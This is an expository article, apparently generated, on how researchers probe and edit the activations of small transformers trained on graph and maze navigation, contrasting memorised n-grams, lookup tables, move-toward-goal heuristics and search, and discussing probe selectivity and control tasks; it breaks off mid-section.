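# Navigation Rules or Memorised Sequences: What Probing Transformers on Graph Tasks Shows

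## Transformers, graph navigation tasks and the tools for looking inside

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, and today's large language models are built on this design. To study how transformers solve problems, researchers often train small ones on navigation tasks, in which the network receives a start and a goal and must produce a route between them. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, used a map of 200 points joined by one-way links. Their training data contained every link, plus complete routes between some pairs of points, while other pairs were held out. A transformer with only one layer reached 99.6% accuracy on 500 of the held-out pairs.

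The model cannot have copied those routes whole, because no training example had the same start and goal. It might have joined overlapping fragments of routes from its training data, applied some rule for choosing among the links out of the current point, or explored several routes internally before producing a first step. Accuracy alone does not show which of these it did. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. To find out what a network did, researchers have to examine the numbers inside it.

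### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word in a chatbot, but in a navigation experiment it is usually a place name, a compass direction or a separator. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

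Training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss for one prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. To generate a route, a program feeds the prompt to the model, picks a next token, appends it and repeats. It picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the model's probabilities (sampling). The loss has no term for distance or for reaching the goal, so a model that represents either does so because it helped to predict tokens.

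Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, describe what happens in between as repeated addition. The token at position $i$ starts as an embedding, a learned vector $r_i(0)$ of $d$ numbers. Each layer $\ell$ then adds two terms to it:

$$r_i(\ell) = r_i(\ell-1) + a_i(\ell) + m_i(\ell)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays available to later ones unless a later addition cancels it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into logits. The model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied has 6 layers, $d = 128$ and about 1.2 million parameters; others in this literature have 48 layers and more than a billion parameters.

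The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position it can attend to, normally itself and the earlier ones. Softmax turns the dot products of the query and keys into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. Each attention head has its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. In the model of Brinkmann and colleagues, a first-layer head copies the identity of the goal to the position where the model produces the next step. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

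### Graphs, paths and graph distance

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a street map the nodes are intersections and the edges are stretches of street. In a maze the nodes are cells, and a wall is just a missing edge. Edges may be directed, like one-way streets, or undirected. A legal move is a step along an edge that exists, and a path is a sequence of legal moves. The graph distance from one node to another is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. It can differ a good deal from distance on the page:

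```
P --- Q --- R
|           |
S --- T     U
```

T and U are side by side, but no edge joins them, and the shortest path from T to U takes five moves. The right first move from S to U is to P. Moving to T, which looks closer to U, leads into a dead end.

The task is easier to grade on a tree, which has no loops, because there is exactly one path between any two nodes. A graph with loops may have several shortest paths between two nodes, and a fair test has to accept all of them.

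### Two kinds of navigation task

In a fixed-map task every training route comes from one graph. The prompt holds the origin, the goal and the moves so far, and never describes the map, so the model must store the map in its weights. With the small map above, S as the origin and U as the goal, such a prompt could take either of these forms:

```
goal U   S P Q             next token: R
S U   north east           next token: east
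```

The first follows Khona and colleagues, who write the goal, then each node along the route. The second follows Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024), who built routes through Manhattan from taxi records and wrote each as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. A fair test of a fixed-map model uses start–goal pairs absent from training, and both studies held such pairs back.

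In a map-in-prompt task each prompt describes or reveals a new graph, which the model must use at once. The map may come as a list of edges or as an exploratory walk:

```
R U, S P, T S, Q R, P Q   from S to U:   S P Q      next token: R
T west S north P east Q east R south U   from S to U:   next: a shortest route
```

Most studies use edge lists. Brinkmann and colleagues listed the edges of trees with 16 nodes. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, used connected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, with loops allowed. (They count the nodes on a path rather than the edges, so their path lengths are one higher than the distances defined above.) Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had the model output only the next node rather than the whole route. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, used the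 exploratory walk on a four-by-four grid, alternating node names with directions. The edge-list format also suits pretrained language models with no special training on the task. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) gave them mazes of five to nine cells a side, written as connections between coordinates.

Here the test graphs themselves must be new, and researchers commonly also change the node names and shuffle the edges. If the node named P were often near the node named Q in training, a model could rely on the names and ignore the edge list. Cohen and colleagues relabelled the nodes and shuffled the edges of every sample, and Baumgartner and colleagues drew new two-letter names for each walk. Mazes are a partial exception because a cell's coordinates keep their meaning from one maze to the next, even though the walls change.

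Whether the route tokens name nodes or only directions affects how later findings can be interpreted. In `S P Q`, the last token names the current position, so a researcher who decodes Q from the activations may have recovered little more than that token's embedding. In `S U north east`, no token names Q, and the model can only compute it by combining the origin with the moves. Decoding Q from the activations is then evidence that the model computed its position.

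The choice also changes how likely a model is to make a legal move by chance. The Manhattan graph has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, or a little over two exits per intersection, so a random guess among eight compass directions is legal about a quarter of the time. In the 200-node random graphs of Khona and colleagues, a node has about five outgoing edges on average, so a random guess among node names is legal about one time in 40.

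### Tools that read activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Once training ends, the network's weights are the same for every input.

A linear probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen variable from a model's activations using only a weighted sum. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a separate probe for each possible wall of a maze. Every probe took the residual-stream vector at the token that opens the path and predicted a wall when its sum exceeded 0.5. Together the probes could reconstruct the maze from that one vector. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

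A difference-in-means direction needs no such training. The researcher averages the activations over all cases that have some property, then subtracts the average over all cases, or over those that lack it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, computed one for each intersection in a taxi model from Vafa and colleagues:

$$\mathbf{u}_v = \mathbf{c}_v - \bar{\mathbf{c}}$$

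Here $\mathbf{c}_v$ is the mean residual-stream vector when the taxi is at intersection $v$, and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ is the overall mean. On held-out rides, matching a layer 18 vector to the nearest $\mathbf{c}_v$ gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe at the same layer.

With the logit lens, researchers apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as if it were the last layer's output, and see which tokens score highly. Beckmann and colleagues did this to the mean vector of each intersection at layer 31 of 48 and counted any direction above 1% probability as a legal move. These moves exactly matched the true exits at 99.4% of intersections. Early layers may store information in a form that does not suit the unembedding matrix, so a variant called the tuned lens first trains a linear translation for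 each layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the tuned lens on their mazes.

All of these start from something the researcher already has in mind, either a variable to look for or, with the lens, the model's own output vocabulary, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It addresses superposition, in which a network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features overlap and can interfere. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it must rebuild the original. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list stands for one thing. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained one on the residual stream after the first layer of a maze solver and found entries that were active when a particular pair of cells was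 connected. The researchers still had to label the entries themselves, by fitting decision trees to work out which entry went with which connection.

### Tools that change activations

In an intervention, a researcher edits a model's activations partway through a computation, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This tests whether information that a probe can read also affects what the model does.

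Steering adds a direction to the activations, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{u}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction that separates rides at their destination from rides elsewhere. When they added it at 400 points far from the goal, the stop token became the most probable next token in 98.3% of cases. This never happened without the edit or with a random direction of the same size. They needed the random comparison because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network.

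Ablation removes all or part of a vector. The narrow form removes only the component along one direction, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\mathbf{u}$ for a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$, while a broader form sets the whole vector to zero. Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the vectors at all past direction tokens in a model trained on random walks, then tested whether it could complete a loop of 4 to 12 moves. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers, but did not fall when they did it from layer 8 onward. This suggests that by layer 8 the model had already moved the necessary information from those tokens to other positions.

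Activation patching replaces activations from a model's run on one prompt with those from its run on another. Researchers usually measure the effect as the change in the gap between two logits, one for each prompt's correct answer. Baumgartner and colleagues took the first-layer output at the last direction token of one walk and inserted it into a second walk with a different current node and direction. If the vector encoded a finished answer, the model should have predicted the next node from the first walk, which happened in 2.2% of trials. In 97.4%, it predicted the node that lies in the first walk's direction from the second walk's position, so the vector mostly encoded an instruction such as "east" rather than a destination.

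### Why researchers use graphs

Each of these tools needs a known correct answer to check its results against. For ordinary text, there is often no agreed list of what a model should represent. On a graph, the experimenter can compute the true position after every token, the legal moves from there and the shortest path to the goal, and compare each with the probe's output. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses random walks simple enough that the exact probability of every continuation is known, so the comparison can also include the full prediction a perfect model would make.

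Knowing the graph also lets researchers separate kinds of error that a single score would combine. Khona and colleagues distinguish a misstep, in which the model outputs an edge that does not exist, from a planning failure, in which the route ends at the wrong node. The rates of these errors can differ widely. One small model from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5% of mazes with forks, but only 37.5% of its routes avoided jumping through walls.

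Generated graphs also give researchers control over the training data. A language model trained on much of the web may already have been trained on a test question. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to use generated graphs, where reasoning is easier to distinguish from retrieval. Saparov and colleagues generated new examples throughout training and discarded any that exactly matched a test example. They could also shape the distribution to remove shortcuts, which is nearly impossible with natural text.

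Graph tasks are more general than they might appear, because other problems can be expressed as graphs. Khona and colleagues describe the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as a walk through a graph whose nodes are arrangements of the discs. Saparov and colleagues show that finding a path is equivalent to finding a proof in a simple logic, with propositions as nodes and "if … then" statements as edges. Their small transformers trained in much the same way when the edges were written as English sentences. Neither example shows that large language models handle such problems the way small transformers handle graphs, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues say it is uncertain how far findings from toy models apply to larger ones.

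## How a memorised n-gram, a heuristic and a search algorithm differ

A model that produces a correct route may have used any of several procedures. The main candidates are an n-gram predictor, which chooses the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens in training; a lookup table, which holds one next move for each pair of current node and goal; a move-toward-goal rule, which steps to whichever neighbour seems nearest to the goal; and a search algorithm, which explores several routes before it picks a move. A six-node map is enough to show how they differ:

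```
(0,1) --- (1,1) --- (2,1)
  |                   |
(0,0) --- (1,0)     (2,0)
```

The coordinates give steps east, then steps north. The traveller starts at (0,0) and the goal is (2,0). The only route goes north, east, east and south. Going east first leads to (1,0), a dead end next to the goal. Suppose the training data contain the shortest route for all 30 ordered start–goal pairs except this one. Each route is written as an origin, a goal and a list of compass moves.

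### Four procedures on one map

An n-gram predictor uses only the last $n-1$ tokens. Its probabilities are ratios of counts in the training data:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{\#(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)}{\#(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the weakness of n-grams with the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram predictor uses only "city in", so "London" has no effect on its answer. When the exact context never occurred in training, the usual remedy is back-off, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes as dropping the oldest token and trying again with the rest.

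On the small map, a 3-gram predictor has no examples of the context "(0,0) (2,0)", so it backs off to "(2,0)". Of the four training routes with that goal, two begin with east, one with west and one with south, so it predicts east, which leads into the dead end. If the tokens named nodes instead of directions, a 2-gram predictor at (0,0) would predict (0,1), because the training routes go from (0,0) to (0,1) seven times and to (1,0) five times. That happens to be right, but the predictor would give the same answer if the goal were (1,0).

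A lookup table stores a move $m = T(c,g)$ for each current node $c$ and goal $g$, which makes 30 entries here. One way to fill it is to record every move made at $c$ on the way to $g$ in the training routes. No training route runs from (0,0) to (2,0), but the route from (1,0) to (2,0) passes through (0,0) and turns north there. The table therefore contains the right move for a start-goal pair that is missing from the training data.

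A move-toward-goal rule picks the neighbour with the smallest estimated distance to the goal:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in N(c)} \hat d(x,g)$$

where $N(c)$ is the set of neighbours of $c$. With straight-line distance, (1,0) scores 1 and (0,1) scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the rule goes east. The only way out of (1,0) is back to (0,0), where the rule goes east again, and the traveller shuttles between the two nodes forever. With graph distance, (1,0) scores 5 and (0,1) scores 3, so the rule goes north.

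Breadth-first search needs no estimate. It starts with the set $F_0 = \{c\}$ and expands outwards one move at a time:

$$F_{k+1} = N(F_k) \setminus (F_0 \cup \dots \cup F_k)$$

Here $N(F_k)$ is the set of all neighbours of the nodes in $F_k$. The search records the node from which it reached each new one, stops when it reaches the goal, and traces the route back. From (0,0) it reaches (1,0) and (0,1), then (1,1), then (2,1), then the goal at (2,0). The dead end at (1,0) leads to no new nodes. The route traced back from the goal passes through (0,1), so the first move is north. The search finds this move before the traveller takes a step.

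### Where the distance estimate comes from

With exact graph distances, the move-toward-goal rule always finds a shortest path. If the current node $c$ is $k$ moves from the goal, the next node on a shortest path is $k-1$ moves from the goal. No neighbour can be nearer, or $c$ would be fewer than $k$ moves from the goal. Each step therefore brings the traveller exactly one move closer, and the trip takes $k$ moves.

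Khona and colleagues concluded that their one-layer transformer, whose embeddings approximate graph distance, steps to the neighbour nearest the goal. That largely leaves open whether the model uses memory, a heuristic or search, because the answer depends on how it gets the distances. It might compute them from coordinates, which fails at dead ends. It might have learned them during training and stored them in its weights. Or it might run a breadth-first search backwards from the goal for each prompt, which gives every node's exact distance and makes the "rule" the last step of a search. Stored and freshly computed distances can produce identical routes on the training map, but stored distances are useless on a new map.

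### What counting rules out

The Manhattan map that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 intersections, which gives $4{,}580 \times 4{,}579$, or about 21 million, ordered pairs of origin and goal. Their shortest-path training set has 2.9 million routes, at most one per pair, so it covers at most 14% of the pairs. A model that could only recall whole routes could not produce a route for the other pairs.

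Short n-grams also fail because they don't identify where the taxi is. There are eight compass directions, so a string of four moves can take at most $8^4 = 4{,}096$ values, which is fewer than the number of intersections. In practice such a string narrows down the location even less, because "north, north, north, north" fits any long avenue. After a few moves, the window no longer contains the origin or the goal either. A longer window can keep them, but most long strings never occur in training. The median intersection has two exits, and thirty choices between two exits give about a billion possible strings from a single origin.

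To choose well, the model has to update its current intersection after every move:

$$v_{t+1} = \delta(v_t, m_t)$$

The function $\delta$ gives the intersection that move $m_t$ leads to from $v_t$, so it contains the street map. A model that looks up its next move in a table still needs some form of the map to find the right row. Beckmann and colleagues similarly distinguish between locating oneself, knowing which moves are legal and choosing among them. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong turn, so the turn alone does not show which one failed.

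By published estimates of how much transformers can store, a full table would fit in even the smaller of the taxi models, which has 89.3 million parameters. Each entry is one of eight directions, or three bits, so the whole table takes about 63 million bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the smaller model a capacity of about 320 million bits. Earlier estimates cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) start at 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers on random labels and obtained only 0.78 bits per parameter, but even at that rate the model could hold about 70 million bits.

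The training data could also fill much of the table of next moves. The shortest-path routes contain about 112 million moves, an average of five for each pair of current intersection and goal, but taxi trips cluster in busy areas, so many pairs probably get none. Counting therefore rules out whole-route recall and short n-grams on this task, but not a table of next moves.

### N-gram statistics and transformer outputs

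N-grams do better on ordinary text, where the last few words often narrow down the next one. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how much of a transformer's output they could account for, using rules built from up to seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps each of those tokens, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard, and gets its probabilities by counting which tokens followed matching passages in the training text. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. That rule's most probable next token matched the model's in 79% of cases for a model trained on children's stories, and in 68% for one trained on Wikipedia.

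These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose among 378 rules after seeing the model's prediction. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, matched the children's-story model's predictions only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it can't be used to predict which rule will fit.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed models through training in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used three quantities to predict the log-probability each model gave a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At an early peak, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share explained then fell, most of all in the largest models,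 but stayed at half or above. During this decline, the largest models were already beating smaller ones on standard benchmarks, which Michaelov and colleagues take as a sign that the larger models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues. Two non-transformer architectures went through the same phases, so the pattern probably has more to do with next-word prediction than with how transformers work.

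*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) adds indirect evidence. Contemporary language models can become so good at predicting text that they get worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, and models whose predictions are closest to n-gram probabilities predict reading times best. Some engineers now supply n-gram counts from outside the model. The method in *The COUNT* (2026) turns a fixed table of these counts into an extra vector and adds it to each token's embedding.

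None of this carries over directly to navigation. A model that runs a perfect search will also agree with training counts wherever the training routes were right, so high agreement does not show which procedure the model uses. Cases where the procedures disagree are more informative, and a researcher can construct them on a graph, as with the dead end at (1,0).

The counts can come from the prompt instead of the training data. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) defines an estimator that finds earlier places in the prompt where the last $k-1$ tokens occurred and counts what came next. If a prompt lists the edge `P Q`, this estimator with $k=2$ will predict Q as a possible next node when the route reaches P. It can therefore find legal moves on a map that was never in training without using the goal, so making only legal moves on new maps does not show that a model can plan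 a route.

### What held-out pairs leave open

A model that succeeds on held-out pairs of nodes cannot be recalling whole routes, but it may still be joining fragments of training routes or using a compressed lookup table.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, show what such a compressed table can look like. They trained transformers on routes through a single directed graph, written as a source, a target and the nodes between. In a simplified one-layer version, the score for a candidate next node $k$ is a sum of two stored numbers:

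$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{c,k} + W^V_{g,k}$$

After training, the first matrix records which nodes follow the current node $c$, and the second records which nodes lie on training routes to the goal $g$. On a 100-node graph, the two matrices have 20,000 entries in total, while a table covering every combination of current node, goal and next node would need a million.

This model can handle a pair $(c,g)$ that never occurred together if some neighbour of $c$ lies on a training route to $g$. When no neighbour does, the model would have to combine the facts that $k$ leads to $j$ and $j$ leads to $g$, and the second matrix does not record the combined link. Training lowers $W^V_{g,k}$ whenever routes to $g$ occur and none of them steps to $k$, even if $k$ does lead to $g$. Wang and colleagues found a matching weakness in ordinary transformers, whose accuracy was much lower in most cases on pairs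 that required joining several fragments, even with six layers and six attention heads.

Khona and colleagues had more success with joining route fragments. They trained models on short routes through a layered graph, then asked whether a path existed between nodes farther apart than any pair in training. Models that wrote out the route before answering did better than models that answered directly, and the advantage grew as the training routes got shorter. Writing out the route lets a model add one fragment at a time. Together, the two studies suggest that success on held-out pairs depends on how much joining each pair requires, which overall accuracy does not show.

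### Three grades of reuse

Researchers often ask whether a model has learned a reusable procedure, and "reusable" can mean at least three things. The procedure may work for new start–goal pairs on the training map. It may still work after a forced wrong turn or when the goal is farther away than any in training. Or it may work on a graph that was not in training.

| Procedure | New start–goal pairs | Detours and longer routes | New maps |
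|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-route recall | No | No | No |
| Short n-gram predictor | By luck | By luck | Legal moves only, from counts in the prompt |
| Lookup table | Where training filled the entry | Same, if the model tracks its position | No |
| Move toward goal, stored distances | Yes, if the distances are accurate | Same, if the model tracks its position | No |
| Move toward goal, straight-line distance | Except at dead ends | Except at dead ends | Same, if the prompt gives coordinates and edges |
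| Search | Yes | Yes, up to some length | Yes, if the prompt gives the map |

A detour mainly tests whether the model still tracks its current node. It does not distinguish a table from a rule, because a complete table can also recover from any wrong turn using only the current node and the goal.

Testing a model on longer routes can reveal a limit that testing it on new pairs does not. In a second experiment, Khona and colleagues linked small graphs into chains and gave the model example routes across each link. The model could follow the small graphs in new orders, but it failed on chains longer than any in training.

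Testing a model on new maps is the clearest way to tell stored answers from computed ones, but the test doesn't work for a model trained on one fixed map. Its failure on another city would not show how it navigates its own.

### Is a compressed table a rule?

Any deterministic procedure on a finite map can be written out as a table, so "table" and "rule" are not mutually exclusive. The six nodes of the map form a single bent line. Numbering them along the line, from 0 at (1,0) to 5 at (2,0), gives each node $x$ a position $p(x)$, and the graph distance between nodes $x$ and $g$ is $|p(x) - p(g)|$. These six numbers and the formula replace all 30 entries of the lookup table, including the entry for the missing pair.

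An edit also affects the two forms differently. Changing one entry of the lookup table changes one decision, whereas changing the position of (2,0) from 5 to −1 changes the next move toward (2,0) at three nodes, because all three moves depend on that number. A researcher who can edit a model's stored values can look for the same difference.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers tend towards the shared form. The experiments used a graph in which many long arms branch out from one central node. The models were trained on every edge separately and on complete routes to the tips of some arms, then tested on routes to the tips of others. A model that had stored only a list of edges would have to chain as many lookups as the arm has edges to find the right first step, which should be extremely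 hard to learn without guidance at each step. The models succeeded even on very large graphs. In their node embeddings, the dot product of two nodes' vectors reflected how far apart the nodes were, even for nodes that never appeared together in training.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometric form emerges even when it is no more compact than the list of edges, so saving space does not explain it. On the Manhattan map, an edge list has 9,846 entries, embeddings with 100 numbers per intersection take 458,000, and a full table of next moves has 21 million. The embeddings are far larger than the edge list and far smaller than the table, so size is a poor test of whether a model has a rule. A better test is whether the same stored numbers give right answers for many start–goal pairs, including pairs left out of training. By that test, the two matrices of Wang and colleagues are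 a rule of limited reach, which is to step to a neighbour that lies on a known route to the goal.

### Are many local rules an algorithm?

Suppose a model usually takes the step that brings it closest to the goal in a straight line, but has learned to go north at (0,0) when the goal is at (2,0). This exception avoids one dead end. A city has many dead ends, and a model could learn hundreds of such exceptions, a collection that researchers call a "bag of heuristics". With enough of them, it would produce a correct route between every pair of locations on its map.

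Locality alone does not rule out the collection of patches as a search algorithm, because breadth-first search is also local. At every node, breadth-first search repeats the same instruction, which is to visit the unvisited neighbours of the nodes just reached. The instruction does not get longer as the map grows, and repeating it provably reaches the goal whenever a path exists. The patches, however, differ from place to place, their number grows with the number of dead ends, and they are not guaranteed to give a correct route where training provided no example.

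On a map that the patches fully cover, the patches and a search may produce identical routes, so the test is to change the map. If the edge between (1,1) and (2,1) is removed and one is added between (1,0) and (2,0), a search that receives the new edge list goes east, while the patch still goes north. This test works only if the prompt contains the map. Even then, failure on a large graph could mean that the model never searched or that it ran out of layers, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many search rounds it can complete before each token.

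## What a probe can read and what the model uses

If a probe recovers the direction to the goal from a navigation model's activations, researchers may want to draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the activations contain this variable in a readable form. A stronger one is that the model uses the variable, so that changing it would change the route. The strongest is that the model uses it the way a specific algorithm would, for example by stepping to whichever neighbour is nearest the goal. A good probe score on held-out data supports the first conclusion and an edit to the activations can support the second, but both kinds of evidence can mislead. The third needs more evidence, because several algorithms may predict the same outcome for every edit tried.

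### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues propose a definition that keeps the first two claims apart. They split a network into an early part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations, and a late part $f_2$, which turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$ satisfies

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every state $w$ of the world, at least approximately. Here $\alpha$ is the process that produces the input from the state, and $\varphi$ gives a simplified description of the state. For a maze solver, $\alpha$ writes the maze out as tokens, $\varphi$ lists which cells are connected, and $g$ is a set of linear probes. The function $g$ has to be simple because a complex one could extract almost anything that the input contained, and its success would say little about the network.

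Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. It is "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of the output, which researchers test by editing that state.

Counts of which words occur near one another in text already contain a rough linear map of world geography, so Li and colleagues argue that finding such a map inside a language model does not by itself show that the model learned it. The evidence is stronger for a maze solver, because its prompt lists the connections in random order. A linear function of the raw tokens can count how often each cell appears but cannot, in general, identify which cells are connected.

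To show why causality needs its own condition, Li and colleagues imagine activations with two blocks of numbers. The first block holds an accurate map, but the later layers use only the second. A probe would find the map, even though editing it would not change the model's output.

The definition is deliberately weak. It requires a network to represent the current state, but not how a move would change that state. A network can therefore meet all of these conditions without planning.

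### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. In this control task "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising what goes with it. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

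$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points).

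If the route tokens name nodes, a probe that predicts which quarter of a map the traveller is in could identify the current node and memorise its quarter. A control task would assign each node a random quarter to measure how well the probe can memorise. Testing the probe on nodes left out of its training data is stricter, because it can't have memorised their quarters.

For numerical variables, such as distance, there is no accuracy to subtract. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead compares the probe's error on the real values, $E_{\text{real}}$, with its error on randomly shuffled ones, $E_{\text{control}}$:

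$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{real}}}{E_{\text{control}}}$$

A probe that misjudges real distances by two moves on average, and shuffled ones by eight, has an error reduction of 0.75.

Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. But low selectivity does not always mean a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Each label depends on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so they supply part of the information the control task needs.

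### What an untrained network already carries

Even a selective probe may be reading something that training did not put there. Suppose a prompt consists of $t$ moves on a square grid. In a randomly initialised attention head, the queries and keys are usually so small that the head attends almost equally to every earlier token. Its output is then roughly an average of the value vectors:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{t}\,\mathbf{v}_m$$

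where $n_m$ is the number of moves in direction $m$. The four random vectors $\mathbf{v}_m$ almost always point in independent directions, so a linear probe can recover each share $n_m/t$. For routes of a fixed length, the traveller's displacement from the start, $(n_{\text{east}} - n_{\text{west}},\ n_{\text{north}} - n_{\text{south}})$, is a linear function of those shares. The probe can therefore locate the traveller in a network that has never been trained.

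The usual remedy is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and report the difference between the two results. Li and colleagues recommend such a random network when the input and the activations differ so much in size that "equally simple" functions are hard to compare. In the grid example, the displacement also fails their test for a learned world model, because counting the tokens in the prompt is enough to compute it.

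### Goal direction or next move?

Probe results can also be misleading when a trained network represents something that only correlates with the target. In navigation, the hardest pair to separate is the direction to the goal and the next move, because good routes mostly head towards the goal. Even on the six-node map with its dead end at (1,0), the correct first move reduces the straight-line distance to the goal for 23 of the 30 start–goal pairs.

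Suppose that in a set of test states the compass direction of the goal matches the next move 80% of the time, and that the activations contain the next move but nothing about the goal. A "goal direction" probe can then score 80% by outputting the next move, against 12.5% for a random guess among eight directions. The error shows up only in the other 20% of states, where the two directions differ. On the six-node map, for example, a traveller at (0,0) with the goal at (2,0) has to go north although the goal is due east. A probe that reads the planned move will output "north" here instead of "east".

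The probe's training data must include such states too. If the two variables always agree there, they produce identical labels, and the probe may learn whichever is easier to read. A better training set makes every goal direction equally common for each next move, so that the move alone can't predict the goal direction. Any score above chance must then depend on other information. Some combinations are scarce on real maps, because a shortest route rarely leads directly away from its goal except around dead ends, rivers and one-way streets.

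Another option is to keep the natural data and change the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in states taken from a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether patching in a given state would recover the right answer, but earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The average advantage was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, measured as the difference in the probability of ranking a random successful state above a random failed one. The navigation version would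 shuffle goal directions among states that share the same next move. The gap between the real and control probes would then measure what the activations reveal about the goal beyond what the next move reveals.

Neither method rules out the possibility that the probe computes the displacement to the goal itself. If the activations contain the current position $\mathbf{c}$ and the goal position $\mathbf{g}$ as coordinates, the displacement $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{c}$ is a linear function of the two, so a linear probe can compute it even if the model never does. This matters for the Manhattan taxi model, in which Beckmann and colleagues found a readable direction to the goal. It is also a reason to edit a variable as well as read it.

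### Maze connections that probes could read

In transformers trained on mazes, the results of reading a feature with a probe can differ greatly from the results of editing it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' probes for maze walls worked best at the second layer of the strongest solver, and probes on several other accurate solvers were more than 90% accurate at an early layer.

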